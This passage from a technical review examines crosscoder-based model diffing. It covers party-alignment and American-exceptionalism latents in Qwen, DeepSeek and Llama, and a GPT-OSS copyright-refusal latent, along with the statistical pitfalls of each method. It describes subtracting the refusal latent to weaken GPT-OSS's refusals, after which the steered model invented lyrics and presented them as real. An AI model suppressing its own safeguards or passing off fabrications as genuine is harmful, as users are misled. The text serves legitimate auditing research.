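| Taiwan | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 of 5 |
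| All political themes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 | |

The main findings come from seed 1, the run that found by far the most themes. The other two runs with 5 per cent reserved found three and four themes, hardly more than the run with 3 per cent. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that larger reserves help find narrow latents. This is plausible, but with only one run at each smaller size, the random starting point could explain much of the difference.

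The counts also depend on how loosely one matches labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken publish the labels for every run but report the 30-prompt ratings for only one latent per theme, so "found" means that a run had a latent with a related label. For party alignment, seed 2's label concerns authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones, while seed 3's lists Tibet, Taiwan and the Tiananmen protests. The labels for lending match even less closely. Only seed 1's mentions debt traps, and seed 3's covers foreign aid and influence, including Russia's in the Middle East.

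In the 3 per cent run, American exceptionalism was matched to a latent for political rhetoric with strong claims about American politics and achievements. Without that match, the count would be 3 of 5. The same run also had a latent for partisan conflict in American politics. It sounds much like the one in the ordinary crosscoder, but the published comparison lists that theme as found only by the ordinary crosscoder.

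The best-supported result is therefore that every run put at least one latent about Chinese politics or authoritarian rule in Qwen's reserve. The ordinary crosscoder also had such a latent, at rank 1,898. A cutoff matching the size of the 1 per cent reserve (1,310 latents) would exclude it, which gives the DFC a clear advantage at that size, but one matching the 3 per cent reserve (3,932 latents) would include it. The American partisan latent, at rank 6,063, falls only just within a cutoff matching the 5 per cent reserve.

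At the two larger widths, the DFC's advantage is in American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese themes, for which the ordinary crosscoder had no latents. The size of that advantage is hard to judge because there was only one ordinary run and the DFC with seed 2 also lacked several of these latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken report no steering results for the ordinary crosscoder's two political latents, so it is unclear whether those latents would control the models' answers as well as the DFC's do.

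### Latents that appear in both reserves

Most of the 602 flagged latents concern subjects that both models must handle. Violence, hacking and sexual content account for 63 per cent of the flagged latents reserved for Qwen and 77 per cent of those reserved for Llama.

| Subject of flagged latents | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Hacking and cybersecurity | 51 | 35 |
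| Sexual content | 46 | 141 |
| Drugs | 22 | 14 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | 22 |
| Everything else | 42 | 33 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken list six pairs of similar latents, each with one Qwen-exclusive and one Llama-exclusive latent, and regard them as likely false positives. One pair matches a Qwen latent for hacking techniques with a Llama latent for instructions on exploiting software. They also list latents on equally general subjects, such as self-harm in Qwen and child protection in Llama, for which they found no similar latent among those exclusive to the other model. There may be similar ones among the shared latents.

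Two latents cannot be identified as duplicates from their labels alone. In the medical pair, Qwen's latent responds to health text about risks and bad outcomes, and Llama's responds to unqualified medical advice, so they could be different features on one subject. The DFC gives every latent an activation on the same matched tokens, so one could check whether the two are active together. If they are, a single shared latent could have replaced them. If they are active on different passages, they may be separate features, or one feature that the two models use in different contexts.

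The labels give little support to Jiralerspong and Bricken's other explanation, that the models refuse harmful requests through different internal mechanisms. Most labels describe the subject of a text, such as explicit scenes or assaults, and do not mention refusing. The fact that the models refuse similar requests is therefore weak evidence about whether these latents are involved in refusal.

As a group, the DFC's reserved latents looked more exclusive than the most one-sided latents from an ordinary crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken took 500 random latents from each model's reserved set in the DFC and the 500 most one-sided latents for each model from the ordinary crosscoder, then kept those that were live and interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC latents' exclusivity scores were concentrated near 5. The ordinary crosscoder's scores fell into two groups, with many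 latents scoring 1, so a latent with a very one-sided decoder often has an effect that transfers fully to the other model. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs.

This favours the DFC, but differences in activation frequency could affect the comparison. Stitching maps probably handle rare features worse, so the DFC's reserved latents would score higher for that reason alone if they activate less often than the ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided latents. Comparing latents with similar activation frequencies would show whether this explains the difference.

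Unlike the duplicates, the political latents split consistently between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no Llama-only latent for the Chinese government's narratives and no Qwen-only latent promoting American exceptionalism. In their lists from all five DFC runs, political latents about China are always Qwen-only and those about the United States are always Llama-only. They chose which latents to list, but this split would be surprising if the political latents had ended up in a reserve by chance.

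The split may reflect differences in training data rather than ideology. A model trained on more text about Chinese politics would probably represent the subject in finer detail, and some of that detail would have no counterpart in the other model. This could explain why Qwen has exclusive latents for Taiwan and Hong Kong and Llama has one for Native American history. Only steering results can show that a latent represents a point of view as well as a subject, and only five of the nine political latents in the main run have clear ones.

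### An exclusive representation of a shared concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to how the models represent things, so a Qwen-only latent for party alignment does not mean that Llama lacks information about the party's positions. Llama may represent the same positions with several latents, or with one that the map could not match.

If Llama can describe the party line, a user can presumably also get Llama to argue for it by asking. The exclusive latent then suggests what Qwen does without being asked, but an auditor can't conclude from it that Llama lacks the capability. Anthropic's post is less careful on this point, describing the latent as absent from the American models and the control over exceptionalism as absent from the Chinese one. As far as the stitching map can be trusted, the evidence supports these statements about particular directions, but not about what the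 models can write.

The comparison also does not show how these latents arose. Anthropic's post says the developers may have trained these behaviours deliberately, or the behaviours may have arisen unintentionally from the training data. Both are plausible for Qwen. Its developers could have trained it to refuse certain questions, and it could have learned to repeat official positions from Chinese web text that already follows them.

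Comparing Qwen3-8B with its own base model could help show whether the party-alignment latent comes from the original training text or from later training. It probably comes from the original text if the base model already uses the party-alignment direction in the same way, and from later training if only the finished model does. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirrored latents in preliminary experiments with this kind of comparison, so a DFC might put a party-alignment latent among the exclusive latents of both models, which would not settle the question.

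## GPT-OSS-20B compared with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B

For their second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken paired GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model with width 2,880, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a dense model with width 4,096. They compared layer 12 of GPT-OSS, halfway through its 24 layers, with layer 16 of DeepSeek's model, slightly before the middle of its 36.

The paper presents three main latents from this comparison. GPT-OSS has one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and one for the name ChatGPT, and DeepSeek's model has one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The paper treats the party-alignment latent as a replication of its finding in Qwen3-8B, and the copyright latent as evidence that a DFC can find differences nobody was looking for.

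All three latents received the top exclusivity score of 5, and steering the other model with them had almost no effect. As in the first comparison, both results probably depend on the same stitching map.

### From 13,066 reserved latents to three

| | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Live after training | 6,532 | 6,505 |
| Live and interpretable | 5,455 | 5,376 |
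| Flagged by Claude | 276 | 185 |
| Presented as main findings | 2 | 1 |

The paper's breakdown of results puts the reserve at 6,533, but its training settings list 6,554, which is 5 per cent of the dictionary.

Almost every latent reserved for a single model was live, whereas in the first comparison a tenth of those reserved for Qwen and a fifth of those reserved for Llama were dead. The settings for this pair revive more dead latents at a time, and some of the revived latents may duplicate shared features, so the higher proportion of live latents doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's model differ more than Qwen and Llama do.

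Most of the 461 flagged latents again concern general subjects, and some subjects appear among both models' exclusive latents. For each model, about a third of the flagged latents are in a catch-all category for other harmful content.

It is unclear why the ChatGPT latent passed this filter. Its label refers only to descriptions of OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation or company, which match none of the harms named in the flagging prompt. The copyright latent is easier to explain, since Claude may have counted declining to reproduce a text as "information filtering", which the prompt lists. But the prompt doesn't mention copyright either, so finding this latent was partly luck.

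### The copyright latent

The copyright latent's label describes AI responses that decline to reproduce creative works, particularly song lyrics. Steering can test this behaviour directly, whereas most of the flagged latents in the first comparison had labels that only described a subject.

Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote 30 requests for well-known works, such as the opening of a Harry Potter novel or a few lines of a Queen song, and 30 harmless questions about topics such as houseplants and photosynthesis. Claude rated every answer from 1 to 5 for refusal and for coherence. They steered in both directions on the harmless questions, but only subtracted the latent on the requests for well-known works, at strengths down to −4.

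Without steering, the reasoning GPT-OSS wrote before answering the Harry Potter request stated that the text was copyrighted and that it had to refuse. Subtracting the latent reduced such refusals, but GPT-OSS mostly invented text instead of reciting the real work. At −4, it offered to write an opening in J. K. Rowling's style but stopped without writing one. When asked for lines from a Taylor Swift song, it made some up and presented them as real. Its output also became much less coherent. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that the latent controls refusal, not that subtracting it gives access to memorised text.

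The loss of coherence makes even that claim less certain. A strength of −4 subtracts four times the latent's highest natural activation, which might reduce refusals simply by damaging the model. In the published examples, the answers at −4 also lack the written reasoning in which GPT-OSS normally considers its policy. If steering removed that step, refusals unrelated to copyright might disappear too. One could check this by subtracting an unrelated latent at the same strength, or by testing whether GPT-OSS still refuses other kinds of forbidden requests.

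Adding the latent gives better evidence, because a strength within its natural range was enough to change GPT-OSS's responses. When reasoning about photosynthesis at +0.8, GPT-OSS considered whether an explanation might be copyrighted, concluded that a summary was allowed, and answered normally. Its reasoning about houseplants included a reminder not to provide copyrighted text. In another example, it refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright. The latent seems to make GPT-OSS consider copyright, which sometimes leads to a refusal.

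Jiralerspong and Bricken tested different random seeds and reserve sizes only on Llama and Qwen, so it is unclear how reliably the copyright latent would reappear in another run.

### The ChatGPT latent

Adding the other GPT-OSS latent can make the model say that it is ChatGPT. But on 30 everyday questions, GPT-OSS reliably mentioned GPT or ChatGPT only at strengths where its coherence had already dropped.

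The published answers suggest that the rating partly measures this breakdown. At +3 and +4, GPT-OSS kept repeating in its reasoning that the user had said "You are ChatGPT, a large language model". This sounds more like a system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before a conversation, than a claim about itself. The rating depends on the number of mentions, and six or more get a 5, so a model stuck repeating this sentence gets the top score.

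The association with OpenAI also may not be exclusive to GPT-OSS. In the first comparison, Qwen3-8B described itself as a model trained by OpenAI when Jiralerspong and Bricken steered it with either of two translated Llama latents, one for question-and-answer dialogue and one for punctuation. It may have learned the phrase from ChatGPT's answers on the web. DeepSeek's model comes from the same base model as Qwen3-8B, so it could have a similar association that the stitching map missed.

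### Party alignment in a model built on Qwen

The latent in DeepSeek's model responds to text about China, its government and politically sensitive topics. Steering with it had much the same effect as in Qwen3-8B, and Claude's coherence ratings stayed high. When asked about the Uyghurs, the unsteered model wrote about economic development and equal rights. With steering at −2.0, the model mentioned discrimination and criticism of the government's policies, but also separatism and terrorism. At +3, an answer about population control became several hundred words of repetitive praise for the government.

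Jiralerspong and Bricken describe this as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but the two Chinese models are closely related. According to the copy of DeepSeek's model card on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528* page, DeepSeek started from Qwen3 8B Base, Alibaba's model before its training as an assistant, and trained it further on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528. The tokenizer configuration also comes from R1. LM Studio's catalogue entry, *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025), gives the same account.

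Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's model therefore had the same pretraining, and each company added its own later training. If party alignment comes from pretraining, the second comparison mostly repeats the first finding in another model built from the same base. The finding is more independent if the alignment comes from later training. DeepSeek's training clearly changed the model in other ways, since its version scores 86.0 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.0 per cent for Alibaba's.

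The unsteered answers about the Uyghurs suggest that later training affects how the models treat these subjects. Qwen3-8B mentioned allegations of mass detention, while DeepSeek's model left them out and gave only the official position. However, these answers come from a single question and don't show where the latent comes from.

Because the two Qwen-based models share an ancestry, their coordinates should still mean roughly the same thing, so their party-alignment vectors can be compared directly, which is impossible for unrelated models. One could train both DFCs on the same layer of the two Qwen-based models and measure the angle between the party-alignment decoder vectors, or steer each model with the other's vector. If the vectors were nearly parallel, both models would probably have inherited the direction from the base.

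An independent replication would need a Chinese model with its own pretraining, because DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is based on Qwen. The comparison still adds a second American model, GPT-OSS-20B. To the extent that the stitching map is reliable, neither Llama nor GPT-OSS has a close counterpart to the party-alignment direction.

### Could the models' answers have revealed the copyright difference?

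Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political latents because of earlier work on censored topics. They did not know about the copyright difference beforehand, and they cite it as a sign that the method can uncover "unknown unknowns". The example shows that researchers can find a real difference by reading the latents' labels, without suspecting it first.

But anyone who asked both models for song lyrics would probably have noticed this difference within a few prompts, because GPT-OSS's written reasoning cites copyright as the reason for refusing. Someone would first have to think of asking for lyrics, though an automatic comparison of the models' answers to a broad set of prompts might remove that need.

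Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two such methods. Both need only the models' answers, so they also work on closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot read. The researchers gave each pair of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and collected the answers.

One method uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the differences between each pair of answers. An algorithm groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, for example that one model gives shorter answers. The method keeps a group only if at least 65 per cent of its differences point to the same model.

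The other method passes the prompts and answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find latents that are active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Gemini then turns these into hypotheses. The latents come from Llama, so they describe the text rather than the internals of the models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge model decided which of the two answers showed the behaviour more strongly, if either did, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. The frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the judge saw a difference, and the accuracy $a$ is the share of those on which the hypothesis named the right model. A score in the style of earlier work combines the two:

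$$f\,(2a-1).$$

A behaviour that appears on 10 per cent of prompts, always in the predicted model, gets the same score ($0.1\times1=0.1$) as one that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55 per cent of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore report frequency and accuracy separately. Separate reporting matters for a behaviour like copyright refusal, which is probably rare in ordinary use but easy to attribute when it occurs.

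They compared three pairs of models:

- **A Qwen model and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice.** Both methods found the harmful advice. The language-model method's hypothesis was right every time it applied, which was on 3.4 per cent of the new prompts, or 17 of 500. Only this method noticed that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, at 68 tokens on average against 496.
- **A Gemma model and a version fine-tuned to assume that the user is female.** Neither method found the assumption. A later check showed that the model never stated it outright, that few of the prompts were suited to bringing it out, and that even on those it affected the answers only rarely and inconsistently. Both methods instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as less detailed answers.
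- **Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** Both methods found undocumented changes in formatting. The share of answers with tables, for example, rose from 0.7 per cent in the stable version to 13.9 per cent in the preview.

The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the language-model method described differences in more general terms. For example, it reported that the Gemini preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

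Whether such a method would find GPT-OSS's copyright refusals depends on how many prompts ask for protected text. If 3.4 per cent did, the same share that brought out the harmful advice, 1,000 prompts would include about 34 cases, probably enough to form a group. If only 0.2 per cent did, there would be two, and the method would probably miss them. Running the method on GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's model would test this with relatively few queries. Listing the differences takes one query per prompt, while labelling the latents for one DFC experiment took about 500,000 queries, in addition to the training.

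### What an internal comparison adds

A DFC can find a difference without either model showing it in an answer. It compares how the models process existing text, half of which came from people's conversations with chatbots. It could therefore learn the copyright latent from other chatbots' refusals, even if nobody asked GPT-OSS for lyrics.

The hidden assumption about the user's gender is the kind of difference this should help with most. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it, but they did not test one. But a DFC has little chance of learning a latent for a behaviour whose trigger is missing from its training text.

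The other advantage is that a latent provides a direction for steering. The answers alone can show that GPT-OSS refuses requests for lyrics and DeepSeek's model does not, but not what inside GPT-OSS leads to the refusal. Adding the copyright latent at +0.8 made GPT-OSS consider copyright when asked about photosynthesis, which is evidence that this direction influences the behaviour.

Once the models' answers have revealed a difference, however, one can also find such a direction without a crosscoder. As in the test suggested for Llama, one could steer GPT-OSS with the difference between its average activations on requests it refuses because of copyright and similar requests it answers. If this worked as well as the latent, the DFC would be useful mainly for suggesting what to look for.

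## A mixture-of-experts model compared with a dense model

GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek's model differ in training data as well as architecture, so comparing them can't show that a latent is due to architecture alone. In March 2026, three researchers published a crosscoder comparison of two small models trained on the same text, one a mixture of experts and the other dense. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore uses only a fraction of its parameters, called its active parameters, on any one token.

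Both models have five layers and the same number of active parameters. The researchers trained them on about one billion tokens of scientific papers, code and English stories, then trained a crosscoder on the third layer. They concluded that the mixture-of-experts model develops more specialised representations, while the dense model spreads information over broader features.

Both models were trained on the same text, so differences in data can't explain differences in their features. Those differences could come from architecture or from total size, because a mixture-of-experts model has more parameters in total than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Two models trained separately can also learn somewhat different features by chance.

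### Sorting latents after training

The crosscoder combines BatchTopK with designated shared latents, which have tied decoders and a lighter sparsity penalty. All other latents are free, and the researchers sorted them after training by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. A DFC instead fixes the exclusive latents before training and lets a shared latent have different decoder vectors in the two models. Sorting after training has the advantage that the number of exclusive latents is not set in advance and can differ between the models.

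| | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts only | 910 | 3.9% |
| Dense only | 3,226 | 14.0% |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82.1% |

The crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance. The dense model has about 3.5 times as many exclusive latents as the mixture of experts, but that figure depends heavily on the cut-offs, which were 0.3 and 0.7. The score is the version of the relative decoder norm that Minder and colleagues use:

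$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert-\lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A\rVert,\lVert d_j^B\rVert)}+1\right).$$

A latent reaches 0.7 on this score when its decoder vector is only 1.67 times as long in A as in B. Even the plain relative decoder norm would reach 0.7 at a ratio of 2.33. Minder and colleagues' cut-off of 0.9 requires a ratio of 5. Many of the 4,136 latents counted as exclusive may therefore write substantially to both models.

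Lindsey and colleagues used the same band, 0.3 to 0.7, to pick out features that persist through an MLP, and called the choice arbitrary. The scores here showed no clear three-peaked pattern, so the cut-offs divide a continuous range, and moving them would change the counts. The lack of clear peaks isn't a fault in the crosscoder, since the clean peaks in earlier work came largely from the L1 penalty.

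Differences in activation scale can also skew the comparison. Minder and colleagues noticed that Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, which shifted the whole distribution of scores towards the chat side. Suppose the dense model's activations were 1.5 times as long as the mixture-of-experts model's and nobody corrected for it. Relative to each model's scale, a latent would then count as dense-only if it were 1.11 times as important to the dense model, but it would have to be 2.5 times as important to the mixture-of-experts model to count as exclusive to that model. This could produce an imbalance like the one in the table even if both models had equally many exclusive features. Rescaling both models' activations before training, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do, removes most of this problem.

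A useful baseline would be the same crosscoder trained on two dense models that differ only in their random starting weights. If this baseline also produced a few thousand exclusive latents, the counts above would be weak evidence for an effect of architecture.

### Why decoder directions mislead here

A low or negative cosine similarity between a shared latent's two decoder vectors can indicate a real change when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. It means little when the models were trained separately, because their coordinates are unrelated.

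*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) illustrates this with an autoencoder that compresses each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. The digits end up arranged differently each time the autoencoder is trained from scratch. The paper describes transformations that preserve the angles within a space but change absolute positions, so a cosine is only meaningful between two vectors from the same space.

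Suppose model A represents three features at angles of 0°, 20° and 90° in a plane, and model B represents the same features in the same arrangement, rotated by 120°. Each feature's directions in the two models then have a cosine of −0.5, although both models represent all three features. The first two features are still 20° apart in each model, and this is the similarity a comparison should detect. With a random rotation in hundreds of dimensions, the cosines would scatter around zero and about half would be negative. We should therefore expect low and negative cosines even if every latent is perfectly shared.

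A fairer test first finds a rotation that lines up the two models. One could take half of the untied shared latents and fit

$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\sum_i\lVert R\,d_i^A-d_i^B\rVert^2,$$

then measure the cosine between $R\,d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ on the other half. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this with vectors for words. A rotation fitted without the word "elephant" carries model A's elephant vector towards model B's own, and the result can steer B. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) also keeps the inputs used for fitting separate from those used for testing, and first reduces the models to a common number of dimensions, so the method works for unequal widths as well. High cosines on the held-out latents would be good evidence of a match. Low ones would be harder to interpret, since the two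 arrangements might differ by more than a rotation.

The designated latents can't provide such evidence, because their decoders are tied and so have a cosine of exactly 1 whatever the models represent. Tying may also explain why the researchers set the designated latents' penalty to about 0.7 times the ordinary one, whereas Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used 0.1 to 0.2 when comparing models with their fine-tuned copies. Under Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' formula, a free latent that adds the same vector to both models incurs only about 2.9 times the penalty of a designated one at a ratio of 0.7, compared with 10 to 20 times at their ratios.

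A plausible reason is that tied vectors fit unrelated coordinates badly, so giving them a very low sparsity penalty would fill the code with poor latents. But a smaller reduction in the penalty also does less to reduce competition among the free latents.

### Are the expert-only latents more specialised?

The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model were active less often. This seems to count against the researchers' conclusion. A latent for a narrow subject should be active on few tokens, so these frequencies suggest that the dense model's large set of exclusive latents is more specialised than the mixture-of-experts model's small set.

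The conclusion could still be right if the frequently active latents are each active on only one kind of text. If a third of the training text were code, a latent active on every code token and nothing else would be active on a third of all tokens but still specialised. A latent active on 3 per cent of tokens, spread evenly over papers, code and stories, would be rarer but less specialised. Measuring how each latent's activity divides among the three kinds of text would help to settle this, without requiring labels for the latents.

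Routing might also produce latents that are active on many tokens. In a model with eight experts that uses two per token, each expert processes a quarter of the tokens on average. A latent that represents the typical output of one expert could be active about that often, and a dense model would have no counterpart to it. Such a latent would reflect the architecture and might not correspond to any property of the text that a reader would recognise.

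A less interesting explanation is competition for latents, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues blamed for the frequent activity of their exclusive latents. The expert-only latents are also frequently active, but the dense-only ones are not, so competition can't be the whole explanation. Frequent activity also doesn't prove that a latent is an artefact. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than a tenth of tokens can capture real features, such as a token's position in the text.

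Interpreting the latents would narrow down these possibilities, but the researchers interpreted none of them. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) includes this step. It compares three mixture-of-experts models with versions fine-tuned to follow users' preferences, using the same score with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9. Between 111 and 157 latents per model counted as exclusive to the fine-tuned version, and a language model labelled each one.

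In two of the three models, more than 80 per cent of these latents were active mainly on the system message, where the user's preferences are stated. They therefore seem to represent what the user asked for more than how the model carries it out. This could not have been learned from the counts alone. Islam and colleagues also checked which experts the router chose more often when a latent was active. Running the same check on the 910 expert-only latents would test the routing explanation.

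Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found separate evidence that experts specialise. They studied 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they trained a classifier that could use only a few neurons from one expert or one dense MLP. A single neuron from an expert was often nearly enough to identify the concept, while single neurons from dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found the same tendency in toy networks trained on synthetic data.

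The test by Herbst and colleagues somewhat favours mixtures of experts. For each concept, they chose the best expert in the whole model, which gives more candidates than a dense model offers, and they used only tokens that the router had already sent to that expert. Their result also concerns neurons inside experts, whereas a layer's activation adds the experts' outputs to the outputs of earlier layers, so specialised neurons needn't lead to specialised latents.

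### Correcting the score for width

The mixture of experts and the dense model must have the same width, or the researchers could not have tied their decoders. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, also sorted latents after training, but with a score that allows for different widths. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Yu and colleagues trained ordinary crosscoders on three models at once: the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher. Their attribution score is model $m$'s share of latent $j$:

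$$\mathrm{MAS}(m,j)=\frac{\lVert d_{mj}\rVert_1/\sqrt{n_m}}{\sum_{m'}\lVert d_{m'j}\rVert_1/\sqrt{n_{m'}}},$$

where $n_m$ is the model's width and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. This sum grows with width even if the vector's ordinary length stays the same. A vector of length 1 spread evenly over 1,536 coordinates has a sum of about 39, and one spread over 3,584 coordinates has a sum of about 60. Without the correction, a teacher of the larger width would get a share of 0.43 of a latent that all three models use equally. Dividing by $\sqrt{n_m}$ brings it back to one third.

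The correction is needed because of how this score measures size. With ordinary lengths, as in the relative decoder norm, scaling the models' activations to the same overall size already makes most of the correction. Yu and colleagues also scale each model's activations to a total variance of 1.

They say a model dominates a latent if its share is above 0.5. With three models, this means its corrected size is larger than the other two models' sizes combined. With two models, 0.5 would only mark equal use. The student in the main comparisons was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has a width of 1,536.

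| Teacher | Width | Latents the teacher dominates, of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 1,536 | 0 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 3,584 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,584 | 30 |

In a further comparison of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the teacher dominated 19 latents. The distilled student dominated none in the three main comparisons. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation changes how the student uses features it already shares with the teacher.

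Latents dominated by one model are not strictly exclusive to it. For those dominated by the two larger teachers, each version of the student had an average share of 0.19, which leaves 0.62 for the teacher. The teacher's share is about 3.3 times that of each student version, below the 4 to 1 ratio that Jiralerspong and Bricken required in their synthetic tests.

The rule also misses latents that both versions of the student use equally and the teacher does not use at all. Each version's share of such a latent is exactly 0.5, so no model dominates it. Adding the two versions' shares would reveal these latents.

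A teacher dominates a latent if its decoder vector is at least roughly twice as long as the student's, a threshold not much stricter than the 1.67 used in the mixture-of-experts study. Only about 0.1 per cent of latents met this condition, compared with the 18 per cent that counted as exclusive to either the mixture of experts or the dense model. The teachers and students come from the same model families and presumably have more in common than two models trained from scratch. Differences in scaling and in the crosscoders' design could also contribute, so the gap does not measure the effect of architecture.

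## One dictionary for four model families, with no exclusive latents

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four models from four developers, with no latents reserved for particular models. They mainly wanted to reduce the work of labeling latents. With a separate sparse autoencoder for each model, someone has to label tens of thousands of latents again after every release, whereas labels for a common dictionary could be reused. Their results also indicate how much of four unrelated models a dictionary can describe without exclusive latents.

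The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 can be active on a token. Ognev and colleagues took activations about 85 per cent of the way through each model, on 3.9 million matched positions from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English educational web pages. To match the positions, they extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure from two tokenizers to four.

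### How the training works

Unlike in an ordinary crosscoder, each model $m$ has its own list of latent activations, which its encoder computes from $x_m$, the model's activation:

$$a_m=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^m_{\mathrm{enc}}(x_m-b_m)+b^m_{\mathrm{lat}}\right).$$

The models have in common only the set $I$ of latents that may be active on a token. Half the time, training picks this set by a joint vote:

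$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right).$$

Dividing by the length $\lVert a_m\rVert$ gives each model the same total weight, even though the typical sizes of the four models' activations differ by a factor of up to about a thousand. In a trial without the division, Gemma supplied 93 per cent of the vote and so practically determined the selection for all four models. The division affects only the selection. Each model's decoder still rebuilds $x_m$ from the undivided entries of $a_m$ that are in $I$.

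The other half of the time, the 128 strongest latents of one randomly chosen model are used for all four. This prepares the dictionary for ordinary use, when a researcher runs only one model and must select latents from that model alone. When Gemma ran alone, its reconstruction score was 0.727 if training had included these steps and 0.155 in a trial that left them out.

Training also uses each model's latent activations to rebuild the other models' activations. To go from Llama to Qwen, for example, it rescales Llama's latent activations to the overall size of Qwen's and passes them through Qwen's decoder. With four models there are 12 such directions, and the loss is

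$$\mathcal L=\frac14\sum_m E(x_m,\hat x_m)+\frac1{12}\sum_{m\neq m'}E(x_{m'},\hat x_{m\to m'})+\frac1{32}\mathcal L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $E$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the target, and the last term revives dead latents.

This design allows a latent that only one model uses, but the loss strongly discourages it. Suppose that capturing a feature reduces $E$ by one unit in every model that has it. A latent for a feature that all four models have then lowers the first sum by $4\times\frac14$ and the second by $12\times\frac1{12}$, or 2 in total. A latent for a feature that only Qwen has lowers the first sum by $\frac14$.

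It also makes the second sum worse, because training keeps every decoder vector at length 1, even in models that lack the feature. Whenever Qwen's latent activations go through another model's decoder, this latent adds a vector that doesn't belong there. If that vector is unrelated to the target and adds one unit of error, the three mappings from Qwen to the other models lose $3\times\frac1{12}=\frac14$, which cancels the whole gain.

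The fixed length also makes the relative decoder norm 0.5 for every latent and every pair of models, so it can't show which latents are shared. That has to be measured from the latents' activations.

### What sharing costs

Ognev and colleagues compared their dictionary with four separate autoencoders of the same size, one per model, and with three earlier kinds of joint dictionary, namely an ordinary crosscoder, USAE and SPARC. In USAE (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*), one randomly chosen model encodes each batch, and every model's decoder reconstructs its own activations from the result. SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025, *SPARC*) selects latents jointly by summing the models' encoder outputs without balancing them, and its loss includes reconstructing one model's activations from another's. USAE and SPARC were both designed for image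 models or for models that combine images and text.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Next-token performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate autoencoders | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

The figures are averages over the four models. In the SharedSAE and SPARC figures, each model selected latents on its own. For the last column, Ognev and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the reconstructed ones and measured how well it predicted the next token. A score of 1 means the model predicted as well as with its real activations, and 0 means it did no better than with every activation replaced by the average.

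SharedSAE therefore explains 96.6 per cent as much variance as the separate autoencoders ($0.803/0.831$). But sharing raises the unexplained variance from 0.169 to 0.197 and the unrecovered performance from 0.037 to 0.043, an increase of about a sixth in each. The loss is still small, given that one set of 32,768 latents replaces four.

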